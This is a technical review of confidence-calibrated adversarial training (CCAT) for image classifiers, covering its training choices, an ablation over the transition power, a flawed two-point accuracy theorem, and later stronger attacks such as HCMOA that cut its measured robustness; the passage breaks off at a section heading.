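CCAT needs clean images during training, whereas standard adversarial training can use perturbed images alone because each one keeps its correct label. If CCAT trained only on perturbed images and the attack always used its whole budget, the target would be uniform for every image. A network could then reach the lowest possible loss by ignoring its input and giving each class a probability of 0.1. The targets for smaller perturbations keep some information about the label, but with $\rho = 10$ it is nearly gone by a quarter of the budget. Stutz and colleagues say in the preprint that without clean images the network would have no incentive to predict correct labels.

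The clean half of the batch provides that incentive and shows the network which images should get high confidence. The two halves conflict because they train the network to give very different confidence to nearly identical images. To be 99% confident on a clean image, the network must score the correct class about 6.8 above each of the others. At 10% of the budget in the direction the attack found, the target corresponds to a lead of only 1.8. Yet the network must keep its large lead in the directions in which clean photographs differ from one another.

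Another reason to mix clean and perturbed images in the same batch is that the networks use batch normalization. It rescales the signals inside the network by their mean and spread over the current batch, and perturbed images can shift both. If clean and perturbed images came in separate batches, the network would scale them differently during training, but at test time it uses one fixed scaling for all images.

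### Training settings

Stutz and colleagues used ResNet-20, a small residual network, on all three datasets, with these settings:

- Batches of 100 images, 50 clean and 50 perturbed.
- 200 epochs (passes through the training images) on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and 100 on MNIST.
- Stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, or 0.075 on CIFAR-10, multiplied by 0.95 after every epoch.
- 40 attack steps per perturbed image, with momentum and a rule that undoes any step that fails to raise the objective.
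- Random crops and contrast changes on SVHN and CIFAR-10, plus random horizontal flips on CIFAR-10.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch takes 500 updates and the full run takes 100,000, each preceded by 40 attack steps. Most of the learning happens early, because the learning rate has fallen to 0.6% of its initial value by epoch 100.

The attack also starts from a different point than standard PGD, which normally draws a random change for every pixel value independently. Among 3,072 draws, the largest is almost certain to be more than 99% of the budget, so standard PGD starts at the edge of the ball, where $\lambda$ is zero. For CCAT, Stutz and colleagues drew a random direction and then a random size between zero and the full budget. They alternated at random between this and starting from the unperturbed image. Both choices make the attack more likely to return perturbations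 of intermediate size, the only sizes at which the transition function matters. If nearly all perturbations had full size, every value of $\rho$ would produce almost the same training targets.

### Choosing the power

Stutz and colleagues trained CCAT with seven values of $\rho$ and attacked each network with PGD-Conf within the perturbation budget used in training. The table reports thresholded robust error, which is roughly the share of wrong answers among attacked images that the classifier accepts. The AUC measures how well confidence separates correctly classified clean images from successful adversarial examples.

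| Network | SVHN robust error | SVHN AUC | CIFAR-10 robust error | CIFAR-10 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-50% | 54.9% | 0.55 | 60.9% | 0.65 |
| CCAT, $\rho = 1$ | 43.0% | 0.74 | 72.4% | 0.63 |
| CCAT, $\rho = 2$ | 44.2% | 0.68 | 70.6% | 0.60 |
| CCAT, $\rho = 4$ | 35.8% | 0.68 | 66.3% | 0.61 |
| CCAT, $\rho = 6$ | 32.8% | 0.64 | 69.8% | 0.54 |
| CCAT, $\rho = 8$ | 42.3% | 0.63 | 65.3% | 0.58 |
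| CCAT, $\rho = 10$ | 38.5% | 0.67 | 63.0% | 0.60 |
| CCAT, $\rho = 12$ | 36.3% | 0.67 | 63.0% | 0.62 |

The main experiments use $\rho = 10$. On CIFAR-10, the error falls as $\rho$ rises, except at $\rho = 6$, and then levels off, but no value beats AT-50% on this seen attack. On SVHN, the error shows no clear trend, and three other values did better than 10.

The jump on SVHN from 32.8% at $\rho = 6$ to 42.3% at $\rho = 8$ suggests that much of the variation has little to do with $\rho$. With about 1,000 attacked images, the choice of images adds uncertainty of about 1.5 percentage points to each figure, too little to explain a gap of 9.5 points. More likely causes are differences between training runs, which cannot be measured from a single figure per setting, and differences in how often the attack got stuck. A higher $\rho$ makes the target flat over more of the ball, which may make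 confident errors harder for the attack to find without making them rarer.

Among the CCAT networks, $\rho = 1$ has the best AUC on both datasets, but the worst robust error on CIFAR-10 and the second worst on SVHN. Robust error is more relevant here because AUC averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that would reject a large share of clean images. Clean accuracy doesn't help in choosing $\rho$, since the error on clean images without rejection stayed between 2.7% and 2.9% on SVHN and between 9.2% and 10.1% on CIFAR-10.

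Stutz and colleagues say they also chose $\rho = 10$ because it generalized better to unseen attacks. That would be the better criterion for a method meant to withstand unseen attacks, but their ablation covers only the seen attack. They also seem to have run the ablation on the same 1,000 test images as their main experiments, which would make the main results slightly too favourable.

A comparison on MNIST in the preprint says more about the shape of the target. There, Stutz and colleagues also tried an exponential transition, $\lambda = e^{-\rho\|\delta\|_\infty}$, which never reaches zero. With $\rho = 7$ and the MNIST budget of 0.3, the correct class still gets 0.21 at the edge of the ball. These were the robust errors:

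| Attack on MNIST | Exponential, $\rho = 7$ | Power, $\rho = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$, budget 0.3 (seen) | 7.7% | 21.9% |
| $L_\infty$, budget 0.4 | 40.0% | 29.0% |
| $L_2$, budget 3 | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| $L_1$, budget 10 | 14.7% | 1.6% |
| $L_0$, budget 15 | 7.8% | 7.8% |

Keeping some weight on the correct label helped against the seen attack but hurt against three of the four unseen ones. This is expected if uniform predictions at the edge of the ball extend outwards, and it supports that hypothesis more directly than the ablation over $\rho$ does. But the comparison covers only one pair of networks on the easiest dataset.

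The exponential formula doesn't divide by the budget, so the same $\rho$ has a quite different effect on colour images. With a budget of 0.03 and $\rho = 7$, the correct class would still get a target probability of 0.83 at the edge of the budget, which makes the method close to ordinary adversarial training. This is consistent with the robust error on SVHN, which was 54.7%, almost the same as for AT-50%.

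### Label smoothing, abstain classes and calibration

Label smoothing, a common training technique, uses the same formula for the target but with a fixed weight. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and ten classes, every training image, perturbed or not, gets 0.91 on its correct label and 0.01 on each other label. Because the target confidence is lowered equally for all images, the targets don't include the difference between clean and perturbed images that a confidence threshold needs. In CCAT, clean images keep their one-hot labels and the weight depends on the size of the perturbation.

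Other methods add an "abstain" class to the network and train it to choose that class on adversarial examples. CCAT keeps only the original $K$ classes and rejects an image when the highest predicted probability is below a threshold.

CCAT adjusts how confidence changes with distance from a clean image. The word "calibrated" in its name can mislead, because in statistics a classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the images where its confidence is 0.7. CCAT doesn't aim for this. A network that met its targets exactly at half the budget would always give the correct label the highest probability, so it would be right every time with a confidence of about 0.1, which is extreme underconfidence. CCAT's confidence is useful for deciding whether to accept an answer, but it is not the probability that the answer is correct.

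### Versions of the paper

The training procedure was essentially the same in all versions of the paper, but later versions added experiments. The first preprint, from October 2019, tested $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks, and the November preprint added $L_1$ and $L_0$ attacks. Stutz and colleagues published the final version in July 2020 at ICML, a machine learning conference, under the subtitle *Generalizing to Unseen Attacks*. It uses the power transition with $\rho = 10$ on all three datasets. Compared with the November preprint, it has larger attack budgets for $L_2$ (from 1 to 2 on CIFAR-10) and $L_1$ (from 7.85 to 24 on CIFAR-10), a revised error measure, more baselines, and an attack that may change only the image border.

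On MNIST, the robust error of CCAT with $\rho = 10$ under the seen attack fell from 21.9% in the November version to 7.4% in the ICML version. It changed by less than one percentage point on SVHN (38.5% to 39.1%) and CIFAR-10 (67.9% to 68.4%), so the new error measure and the revised set of attacks are unlikely to be the cause. The two versions probably used different MNIST networks. They list different step sizes for the training attack, 0.05 and 0.005, which could explain a change on MNIST, although the SVHN and CIFAR-10 ablation figures are identical in both. If the later figure is right, the uniform target raises robust error against seen attacks on MNIST much less than the comparison with the exponential transition suggested.

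## Accuracy on clean inputs and the two-point theorem

Stutz and colleagues claim that CCAT avoids most of the loss in clean accuracy that adversarial training causes, citing measured error rates and a theorem about a toy problem with two inputs. The measurements hold up fairly well. The theorem proves less than they say, and its proof has a gap.

### Two points, one budget apart

In the toy problem, each input is a single number, and only two inputs occur. The input $x = 0$ always has label 2 and occurs with probability $p_0$, and the input $x = \epsilon$ always has label 1 and occurs with probability $1 - p_0$. A classifier can easily label both correctly without an attack, but an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can turn either input into the other.

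Stutz and colleagues compare the classifiers that minimise the expected training loss of each method. Their proposition gives these error rates on clean inputs:

- AT-100%: $\min(p_0, 1-p_0)$.
- AT-50%: also $\min(p_0, 1-p_0)$.
- CCAT: zero, provided that
$$\lambda(\epsilon) < \min\left(\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}, \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right).$$

Here $\lambda(\epsilon)$ is the weight the transition function gives the correct label at the full budget. This weight is zero in CCAT, so the condition always holds.

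### Deriving the result

Let $u$ be the probability the classifier assigns to label 2 at $x = 0$, and $v$ the probability it assigns to label 2 at $x = \epsilon$. The classifier gets both points right if $u > 0.5$ and $v < 0.5$.

**AT-100%.** The attacker moves each input to whichever point has the lower probability for its label, so the loss is

$$-p_0 \ln \min(u, v) - (1-p_0) \ln\left(1 - \max(u, v)\right).$$

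If $u$ and $v$ differ, raising the smaller one lowers the first term and leaves the second unchanged. The best classifier therefore has $u = v$, and among such classifiers the loss is lowest when both equal $p_0$. This classifier predicts the more common label at both points, so it misclassifies the rarer input.

For **AT-50%**, the clean half of the batch adds $-p_0 \ln u - (1-p_0)\ln(1-v)$ to the loss. If $u \ge v$, the total splits into one expression in $u$ and an identical one in $v$, each lowest at $p_0$. If $u \le v$, the loss falls as $u$ and $v$ move towards each other, which again leads to $u = v = p_0$, so adding clean inputs doesn't change the minimum's location.

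**CCAT.** Suppose $u > v$, as in any classifier that gets both points right. The attack then moves every input the full distance to the other point. Each point receives clean inputs with their own label and perturbed inputs with a mixed target. Cross-entropy is lowest when the output matches the average target at each point, which gives

$$u = p_0 + \frac{1-\lambda}{2}(1-p_0), \qquad 1 - v = (1-p_0) + \frac{1-\lambda}{2}\,p_0,$$

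with $\lambda$ short for $\lambda(\epsilon)$. Both are above 0.5 exactly when the proposition's condition holds.

With $p_0 = 0.8$ and $\lambda(\epsilon) = 0$, the two methods give:

| | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct label, common point | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the correct label, rare point | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Clean error | 20% | 0% |

### The gap in the proof

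The proof also has to rule out classifiers with $u \le v$. For these, the attack cannot improve its objective by moving an input, so the perturbation has size zero. The target is then one-hot, and the loss is twice the clean cross-entropy. Its minimum is at $u = v = p_0$, the same classifier that adversarial training produces.

Stutz and colleagues set this minimum aside because it lies on the boundary with the case $u > v$. That would be enough if the loss were continuous there, but it usually jumps. Once $u$ is even slightly larger than $v$, the attack moves every input the full distance and the targets switch from one-hot to uniform. At $p_0 = 0.8$, the loss jumps from 1.001 to 1.417. The two minima therefore have to be compared directly:

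| $p_0$ | Lowest loss with both points right | Lowest loss with the same output at both points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.125 | 1.386 |
| 0.8 | 0.998 | 1.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.887 | 0.650 |

At $p_0 = 0.8$, the error-free classifier has only a slightly lower loss than the constant classifier. At 0.9 its loss is higher, and CCAT's optimum has a clean error of 10%, the same as adversarial training. With $\lambda(\epsilon) = 0$, the proposition is correct only for $p_0$ between about 0.20 and 0.80. Even at 0.8, the constant classifier is a local minimum where gradient descent could get stuck.

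### What happens under attack

The proposition concerns clean error only. Suppose CCAT accepts both points and classifies both correctly. An attacker can then move each input onto the other point, where the classifier gives the other label, so robust error at budget $\epsilon$ is 100%. Adversarial training has a robust error of 20% here because it gives the more common input's label at both points. No classifier that always answers can do better, because the attacker can bring both kinds of input to $x = 0$, where any label is wrong for one of them.

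With a rejection threshold of 0.7, CCAT would reject the rare point, where its confidence is 0.6, so an attacker would gain nothing by moving a common input there. But the attacker could still move rare inputs onto the common point, where CCAT accepts them with the wrong label, so 20% of inputs would remain vulnerable. CCAT would also reject the 20% of clean inputs that are rare. It may reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean inputs, so it cannot use this threshold and has to accept both points.

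Stutz and colleagues conclude from the proposition that CCAT can "improve accuracy while preserving robustness". But in their example, CCAT gains 20 points of clean accuracy and loses 80 points of robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$. Their conclusion could still be true for smaller perturbations, which cannot turn one point into the other, but the proposition doesn't cover them.

### How close real classes are

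The conflict in the toy problem requires two images with different labels within one budget of each other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, looked for such pairs by measuring the $L_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest distances were:

| Dataset | CCAT's training budget | Between two training images | From a test image to a training image |
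|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.212 | 0.220 |

The SVHN training figure leaves out three of 73,257 images: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. All the distances are more than twice the training budget, so almost no training balls around images of different classes overlap. Stutz and colleagues nevertheless name such overlap as the cause of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. These measurements don't cover the random contrast changes they used in training, which could bring some images closer together.

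If all classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust to any perturbation of size $r$. Yang and colleagues prove this with a classifier that picks the class whose nearest member is closest to the input. A clean image is at distance zero from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. A perturbation of size $r$ changes each of these distances by at most $r$, so no other class can become closer than the correct one. For the CIFAR-10 training images, $r$ could be as large as 0.106, more than three times CCAT's perturbation budget.

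The theorem requires knowing every image a class could contain, but a training set is only a sample. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from all the other classes and also far from the known members of its own. A nearest-neighbour rule can therefore misclassify new images even when the classes are well separated.

Another line of work calculates the lowest robust error that any classifier could reach. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, do this for two classes at a time. With equally many images in each class, the calculation pairs each image with one from the other class. If the two are within $2\epsilon$, an attacker can move both to the same midpoint, and a classifier that always answers must get one of them wrong. The pairing with the most such pairs gives the bound:

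$$\text{lowest robust error} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{share of pairs within } 2\epsilon.$$

Pydi and Jog's bound extends the two-point problem to whole datasets. They emphasise that it is above zero in some of their calculations, but it must be practically zero for the training images at CCAT's $L_\infty$ budgets, because almost no pair is close enough.

Trained networks make many more errors than these bounds require. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) found a gap between the lowest possible error and the error of robustly trained classifiers under $L_2$ attacks, and *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, reports the same for the best defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The loss of accuracy must therefore come mostly from how networks learn. Yang and colleagues blame poor generalization, because adversarially trained networks did much better on training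 images than on test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap between training and test performance for two related robust training methods. The two-point theorem, which concerns a toy problem, therefore doesn't explain CCAT's accuracy on real images.

### Measured error on clean images

Stutz and colleagues measured clean error on 9,000 test images per dataset. Without rejection, the error rates were:

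| Training | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.4% | 3.6% | 8.3% |
| AT-50% | 0.5% | 3.4% | 16.6% |
| AT-100% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 19.4% |
| CCAT | 0.3% | 2.9% | 10.1% |

The most important result is on CIFAR-10, where AT-50% adds 8.3 percentage points to the error of normal training and CCAT adds only 1.8. CCAT also had a lower clean error than three robust networks that other groups had trained with different architectures. The errors of those networks ranged from 13.0% to 18.4%, and one of them has about ten times as many weights as the CCAT network.

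On SVHN, the CCAT network was more accurate than the normally trained one. CCAT networks trained with other values of $\rho$ were about as accurate, so the improvement was probably not due to one lucky run. However, the comparison includes only one normally trained network. The differences on MNIST are too small to mean much.

Stutz and colleagues report that CCAT's clean error with rejection is no higher than that of normal training on all three datasets. On SVHN, the error was 2.1% for CCAT and 2.6% for normal training. The claim is doubtful on CIFAR-10, where normal training had an error of 7.4% and the paper gives two figures for CCAT, 6.7% in the main results and 8.7% in the appendix. The higher figure is more plausible because rejection lowered the error by only 0.7 to 1.3 points for the other six values of $\rho$, while reaching 6.7% would require a fall of 3.4 points from 10.1%.

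### Why the soft target costs less accuracy

A uniform target cannot change which label has the most support. Suppose that clean training images at some point in the input space give class $k$ a total weight of $w_k$, and that perturbed images with a combined weight of $m$ also land there. If their targets are uniform, the best output for class $k$ is

$$\frac{w_k + m/K}{\sum_j w_j + m}.$$

In CCAT, perturbed inputs add the same amount to every class, so confidence falls but the most probable class stays the same. In adversarial training, perturbed inputs keep their original labels and can outweigh the clean ones. This happens at the rare point in the toy problem, where clean inputs contribute 0.2 to label 1 and perturbed inputs contribute 0.8 to label 2. CCAT splits that 0.8 equally between the labels, so label 1 has 0.6 and label 2 has 0.4.

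Real images of different classes share features, though they don't land on the same point. Pydi and Jog attribute to Ilyas and colleagues the hypothesis that adversarial examples exploit features that predict the label well but are brittle. Suppose a fine fur texture identifies most cats in clean photographs, and an attacker can replace it with a dog's texture within the budget. Adversarial training still requires the label "cat", so the network has to rely less on the texture and loses accuracy on clean images. CCAT requires only low confidence on the perturbed image, so the network can keep using the texture if it can also recognise signs of tampering.

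The gain in clean accuracy seems to come from the target, not the new attack. Stutz and colleagues also trained a network with CCAT's attack but one-hot targets. Without rejection, its clean error was 3.7% on SVHN and 16.1% on CIFAR-10, about the same as AT-50%. They didn't test which features the networks use, so the explanation based on brittle features remains a conjecture. It would also help explain why CCAT depends so heavily on its rejection threshold, since an attacker can still use any brittle features the network has kept to change the predicted label.

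## Stronger attacks after 2020

Later attacks suggest that much of CCAT's measured robustness on colour images was due to earlier attacks being too weak.

### Gradient masking

A classifier masks its gradients if they give an attacker no useful direction even though an adversarial example lies within the budget. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described the problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). One cause is a step such as rounding, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. Another is scores so extreme that the network's gradients nearly vanish. Masking is often unintentional, and it raises measured robustness without removing any adversarial examples.

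CCAT can mask its gradients through the flat regions that its training target encourages. Suppose that a network's confidence in the wrong label "dog" changes like this along some line away from a photograph of a cat:

| Share of the budget used | Confidence in "dog" |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001 |
| 20% | 0.1 |
| 60% | 0.1 |
| 80% | 0.9 |

PGD starts at the clean image and climbs to the 20% mark, where the slope is zero. If it also undoes every step that fails to raise the confidence, as the attack of Stutz and colleagues does, the confidence stays at 0.1 and the classifier rejects the result. An attack that starts at 70% has a slope to follow and climbs to 0.9.

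An attacker therefore has to tune the attack to the defence, as *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues argues. If a defence contains a step without a usable gradient, for example, the attacker can run the real step forwards and substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Against CCAT, the attacker needs an objective that rewards confident errors and a search that can make progress in flat regions. The 2020 attack, PGD-Conf, already had such an objective.

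### How HCMOA works

Chen and colleagues designed a stronger attack against classifiers that reject low-confidence inputs, the High Confidence Misclassification Outer Attack (HCMOA). This "outer" attack searches the whole perturbation budget for an input that the classifier accepts and misclassifies. They pair it with an "inner" attack that looks for small perturbations the classifier rejects.

For each wrong class $j$, HCMOA looks for the perturbed image with the highest log-probability of that class:

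$$x_j = \arg\max_{\|\tilde{x} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ln f_j(\tilde{x}), \qquad j \ne y.$$

It then keeps the best of these images, the one for the class

$$j^* = \arg\max_{j \ne y} \ln f_j(x_j).$$

In practice, the attack on one image runs as follows:

1. Choose a wrong class and a step size.
2. Start from the clean image or from a random perturbation $\delta = u\,\epsilon\,\delta' / \|\delta'\|_\infty$, where $\delta'$ is Gaussian noise and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. This is the same mix of starting points that Stutz and colleagues used.
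3. Take 200 PGD steps with momentum, and keep the point with the highest objective from the whole run.
4. Repeat this for the other starting points (five random ones and the clean image) and for the other wrong classes.
5. Repeat everything with two more step sizes. The attack succeeds if any step size yields an image that the classifier accepts and mislabels.

The step sizes are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.005 on MNIST, and 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001 on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

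Chen and colleagues compared HCMOA with the older attack, which they call PGD with backtracking. The two differ in several ways:

| | PGD with backtracking | HCMOA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | the most probable one, chosen again at every step | each one in turn |
| Objective | probability, as Stutz and colleagues state it | log-probability |
| Initial step size | 0.001 | three values |
| Steps per run | 1,000 | 200 |
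| Random starts | 10 | 5 for each class and step size |

With nine wrong classes and three step sizes, HCMOA makes at least 135 short runs per image from random starts, while the older attack makes ten long ones. HCMOA computes roughly 30,000 gradients per image, about three times as many as the older attack.

### CCAT's scores under both attacks

Chen and colleagues used a metric called robust accuracy with detection. An image counts as a success if the classifier accepts and correctly labels the clean version, and the attack finds no perturbation that the classifier accepts and mislabels. Rejecting a perturbed image never counts as an error.

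They trained new CCAT networks and attacked them within the seen $L_\infty$ budget (0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two datasets) and within a larger one (0.4 and 16/255):

| Dataset and budget | PGD with backtracking | HCMOA |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, seen | 88.5% | 83.2% |
| SVHN, seen | 64.1% | 45.3% |
| CIFAR-10, seen | 43.7% | 27.7% |
| MNIST, larger | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| SVHN, larger | 62.3% | 9.1% |
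| CIFAR-10, larger | 38.2% | 8.8% |

The SVHN scores for the older attack, PGD with backtracking, should have raised suspicion. Doubling the budget gives an attacker far more room, yet CCAT's robust accuracy fell by only 1.8 points under this attack, compared with 36.2 points under HCMOA. At the larger budget, HCMOA broke at least 53% of the SVHN images after the older attack had failed on them.

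CCAT's failure on CIFAR-10 at the larger budget was already known. Stutz and colleagues had reported an error of 92.4% at twice the training budget, though with a different error measure. The attacks they used were evidently stronger there than the single one that Chen and colleagues reran, so the last row of the table makes HCMOA's contribution look larger than it was. The collapse on SVHN is the more important finding.

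### Why HCMOA finds more errors

Chen and colleagues compare only the two complete attacks, without adding the changes one at a time, so their results don't show how much each change contributes. What follows is inferred from the mathematics and other experiments.

The logarithm is the easiest change to analyse. Differentiating the softmax function with respect to the raw score $z_j$ of the wrong class gives

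$$\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial z_j} = f_j(1 - f_j), \qquad \frac{\partial \ln f_j}{\partial z_j} = 1 - f_j.$$

If a classifier gives "cat" a score of 12 and "dog" and "frog" scores of 0, the probability of "dog" is about 0.000006. The derivative of this probability with respect to the score for "dog" is also about 0.000006, while the derivative of its logarithm is almost 1. If the attacker raises that score by 1, the probability grows by only 0.00001, but the log-probability grows by about 1. Taking the logarithm therefore keeps the gradient from vanishing as the probability $f_j$ approaches zero.

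This helps less than it might seem to, because the two gradients with respect to the pixels point in the same direction:

$$\nabla_x f_j = f_j \, \nabla_x \ln f_j.$$

Standard PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so at any single point $f_j$ and $\log f_j$ give the same step, unless $f_j$ is so small that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. In single precision, this happens only when the score gap exceeds about 100. The logarithm can also matter if the attack uses momentum and adds up raw gradients from earlier steps. With the plain probability, a gradient from a point where $f_j$ is 0.00001 gets about a ten-thousandth of the weight of one from a point where $f_j$ is 0.1, so early steps, where $f_j$ is still small, have almost no influence on the later direction.

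Neither objective helps on a plateau. The gradient of the log-probability is

$$\nabla_x \ln f_j = \nabla_x z_j - \sum_k f_k \nabla_x z_k,$$

which is zero wherever the scores don't change with the pixels. In CCAT's nearly uniform regions, $f_j$ is about 0.1, so it isn't tiny and the logarithm merely makes a weak gradient ten times larger. It's therefore unlikely to explain most of HCMOA's advantage over the older attack.

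Running the attack separately for each wrong class probably matters more. Suppose "dog" starts out slightly more probable than "frog", but within the budget its confidence can reach at most 0.4, while "frog" could reach 0.9. An attack that always targets the most probable wrong class will raise the confidence of "dog" and may never find the high-confidence "frog" error.

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports attacks on several CIFAR-10 classifiers that can reject inputs, including CCAT, within a perturbation budget of 8/255. Accuracy was measured on accepted inputs, with a threshold that may reject at most 5% of correctly classified inputs. CCAT scored 51.7% under PGD with ten restarts and 34.2% under a multi-target attack, which tries the incorrect classes separately. CCAT therefore lost 17.5 points, while the five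 other baselines that faced both attacks lost between 1.4 and 5.5. CCAT's robustness seems to depend unusually heavily on the attacker choosing a poor target class, although the two attacks may differ in other ways.

The search over step sizes is harder to judge. With a step of 0.001, an attack needs about 63 moves in one direction to get from the clean image to the edge of the 16/255 budget. With a step of 0.01 it needs about six, so it can jump over a flat region that would stop an attack with smaller steps. But it can also skip a narrow peak, which is a reason to try several sizes. HCMOA keeps the best point of each run, so it can pass through points of lower confidence without worsening its result, while an attack that undoes every unsuccessful step can't pass through them.

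### Comparison with adversarial training

A low score for CCAT could still be better than the alternative. Chen and colleagues also gave an adversarially trained (AT) network a confidence threshold and attacked it in the same way. For this comparison they combined HCMOA with AutoAttack and counted an image as broken if either one succeeded:

| Dataset and budget | CCAT | AT with a threshold | AT without rejection |
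|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, seen | 83.2% | 91.6% | 84.7% |
| SVHN, seen | 45.3% | 46.1% | 45.1% |
| CIFAR-10, seen | 27.7% | 50.0% | 47.6% |
| MNIST, larger | 75.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SVHN, larger | 5.5% | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 8.8% | 10.5% | 10.8% |

At the larger budget, CCAT keeps a large advantage on MNIST, where none of the other four baselines that Chen and colleagues tested got a single image right. It loses its advantage on SVHN and CIFAR-10. CCAT is clearly behind on SVHN, but the CIFAR-10 gap between 8.8% and 10.5% could be chance with 1,000 test images.

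Against perturbations within the budget used in training, CCAT does no better than AT with a confidence threshold on any dataset, and on CIFAR-10 it is 22 points worse. It is also 20 points worse than an adversarially trained network that never rejects an input, even though the measure does not penalize CCAT for rejecting perturbed images.

For SVHN at the larger budget, CCAT's figure is 5.5% here and 9.1% under HCMOA alone, presumably because AutoAttack broke another 3.6% of the images. AutoAttack searches for any misclassification without specifically trying to raise confidence, so HCMOA must have missed some errors that were fairly easy to find. CCAT's figures are upper limits, and a better attack could lower them further.

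However, CCAT remained more accurate on clean images in the new networks. It accepted and correctly labelled about 84.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 78.8% for AT with a threshold. On SVHN the figures were 91.4% and 87.6%. These percentages are the acceptance rate multiplied by the accuracy on accepted images.

### Limits of the 2023 test

Chen and colleagues attacked CCAT networks they had retrained rather than the original ones. On MNIST they used LeNet, a smaller and older architecture than the ResNet-20 of the 2020 paper. They trained each network only once. The ablation over $\rho$ showed that CCAT's robust error can differ by several points between similar training runs, so small gaps in the tables mean little. Training differences seem unlikely to explain the drop from 62.3% to 9.1%, since both attacks targeted CCAT networks from the same training setup.

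They also set the rejection threshold differently. On SVHN and CIFAR-10 they reject 5% of the correctly classified clean images, whereas Stutz and colleagues allowed 1%. A higher threshold makes it harder for an attacker to get a wrong answer accepted, but it also turns more clean images into errors. Any confident error that passes the higher threshold also passes the lower one, so lowering the threshold can improve the result only for images whose clean version was rejected at the higher threshold and is accepted at the lower one. These are about 4% of the correctly classified images. Under the 1% rule, CCAT's robust accuracy on these networks could therefore be at most about four points higher, and it could be lower.

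The error measure also differs, so the 2023 percentages can't be subtracted from the 2020 ones. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two attacks, because Chen and colleagues scored both the same way.

The most important limit of the 2023 test is that it used only $L_\infty$ attacks. Much of the evidence for CCAT's claim to generalize comes from $L_2$, $L_1$ and $L_0$ attacks and the attack that changes only the image border, and Chen and colleagues retested none of these. Their results still put an upper bound on $L_2$ robustness for colour images, because the 2020 paper's $L_2$ budget of 2 allows every change within the seen $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on these images. Every adversarial example that HCMOA found within the seen budget is therefore a valid $L_2$ adversarial example, and the retrained networks' robust accuracy under the $L_2$ budget can't be above 45.3% on SVHN or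 27.7% on CIFAR-10. The results give no such bound for MNIST or for the other norms.

### Scores from other groups

Two other groups used CCAT as a baseline for their own methods. Neither aimed its attacks at CCAT's rejection rule, and CCAT looks considerably better in most of their results.

Pang and colleagues trained CCAT on a ResNet-18 with its official code. Under PGD with 100 steps and ten restarts at 16/255, its accuracy on accepted inputs was 45.1%, compared with 34.8% for an adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold and 37.6% for one trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. This lead does not confirm that CCAT generalizes to larger perturbations, because PGD here maximized the ordinary classification loss instead of confidence. Under HCMOA and AutoAttack at the same budget, CCAT has no lead over adversarial training. Pang and colleagues also designed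 attacks that target both the classifier and its rejection rule, but they did not run them on CCAT.

They also tested images with ten natural kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and JPEG compression. For all ten, CCAT had higher accuracy on accepted images than every network trained another way. In fog, it scored 76.3%, and the next best network scored 63.6%. No attacker searches for the worst case here, so weak attacks can't have inflated this result. CCAT's high clean accuracy may explain it more than its rejections do.

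Pang and colleagues suggest that CCAT is weak because its training calibrates the probability of the correct class, while its rejection rule uses the largest probability, which belongs to another class when the answer is wrong. This is only partly right, since the uniform part of CCAT's target also limits the probability of every wrong class. The training attack may miss many of the points where a wrong class has high confidence, in which case training never applies the target to them.

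Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023), in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, report the most favorable result for CCAT. They attacked it on MNIST with white-box PGD from a standard software library, using $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ budgets. At every threshold above zero that they tried, CCAT rejected all the perturbed images and made no errors, even at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3. HCMOA left CCAT with a robust accuracy of 83.2% at that budget, and clean images that CCAT rejects or gets wrong account for only about 2 of the missing 17 points. Fentham and colleagues recommend their own method as an alternative to CCAT if some errors are acceptable. Their attacks ignored the rejection rule, so the results can't justify choosing CCAT when no errors are acceptable.

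Their experiments also show that CCAT can reject perturbed images it would have labelled correctly. They made the perturbed images with a different network, at a budget of 0.05. Without a threshold, CCAT would have labelled 91.2% of them correctly. With a threshold of 0.3, which rejected only 0.1% of clean images, it rejected all the perturbed ones.

Chen and colleagues found the same sensitivity with their inner attack, which lowers the classifier's confidence. For every test image from SVHN and CIFAR-10, their attacks found either an accepted wrong answer within the seen budget or a rejection using at most 5% of that budget, which is 0.4 of a brightness step. Against an adversarially trained network with a threshold, they succeeded on only 54% of the SVHN images and 50% of the CIFAR-10 images.

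### Testing an attack with planted errors

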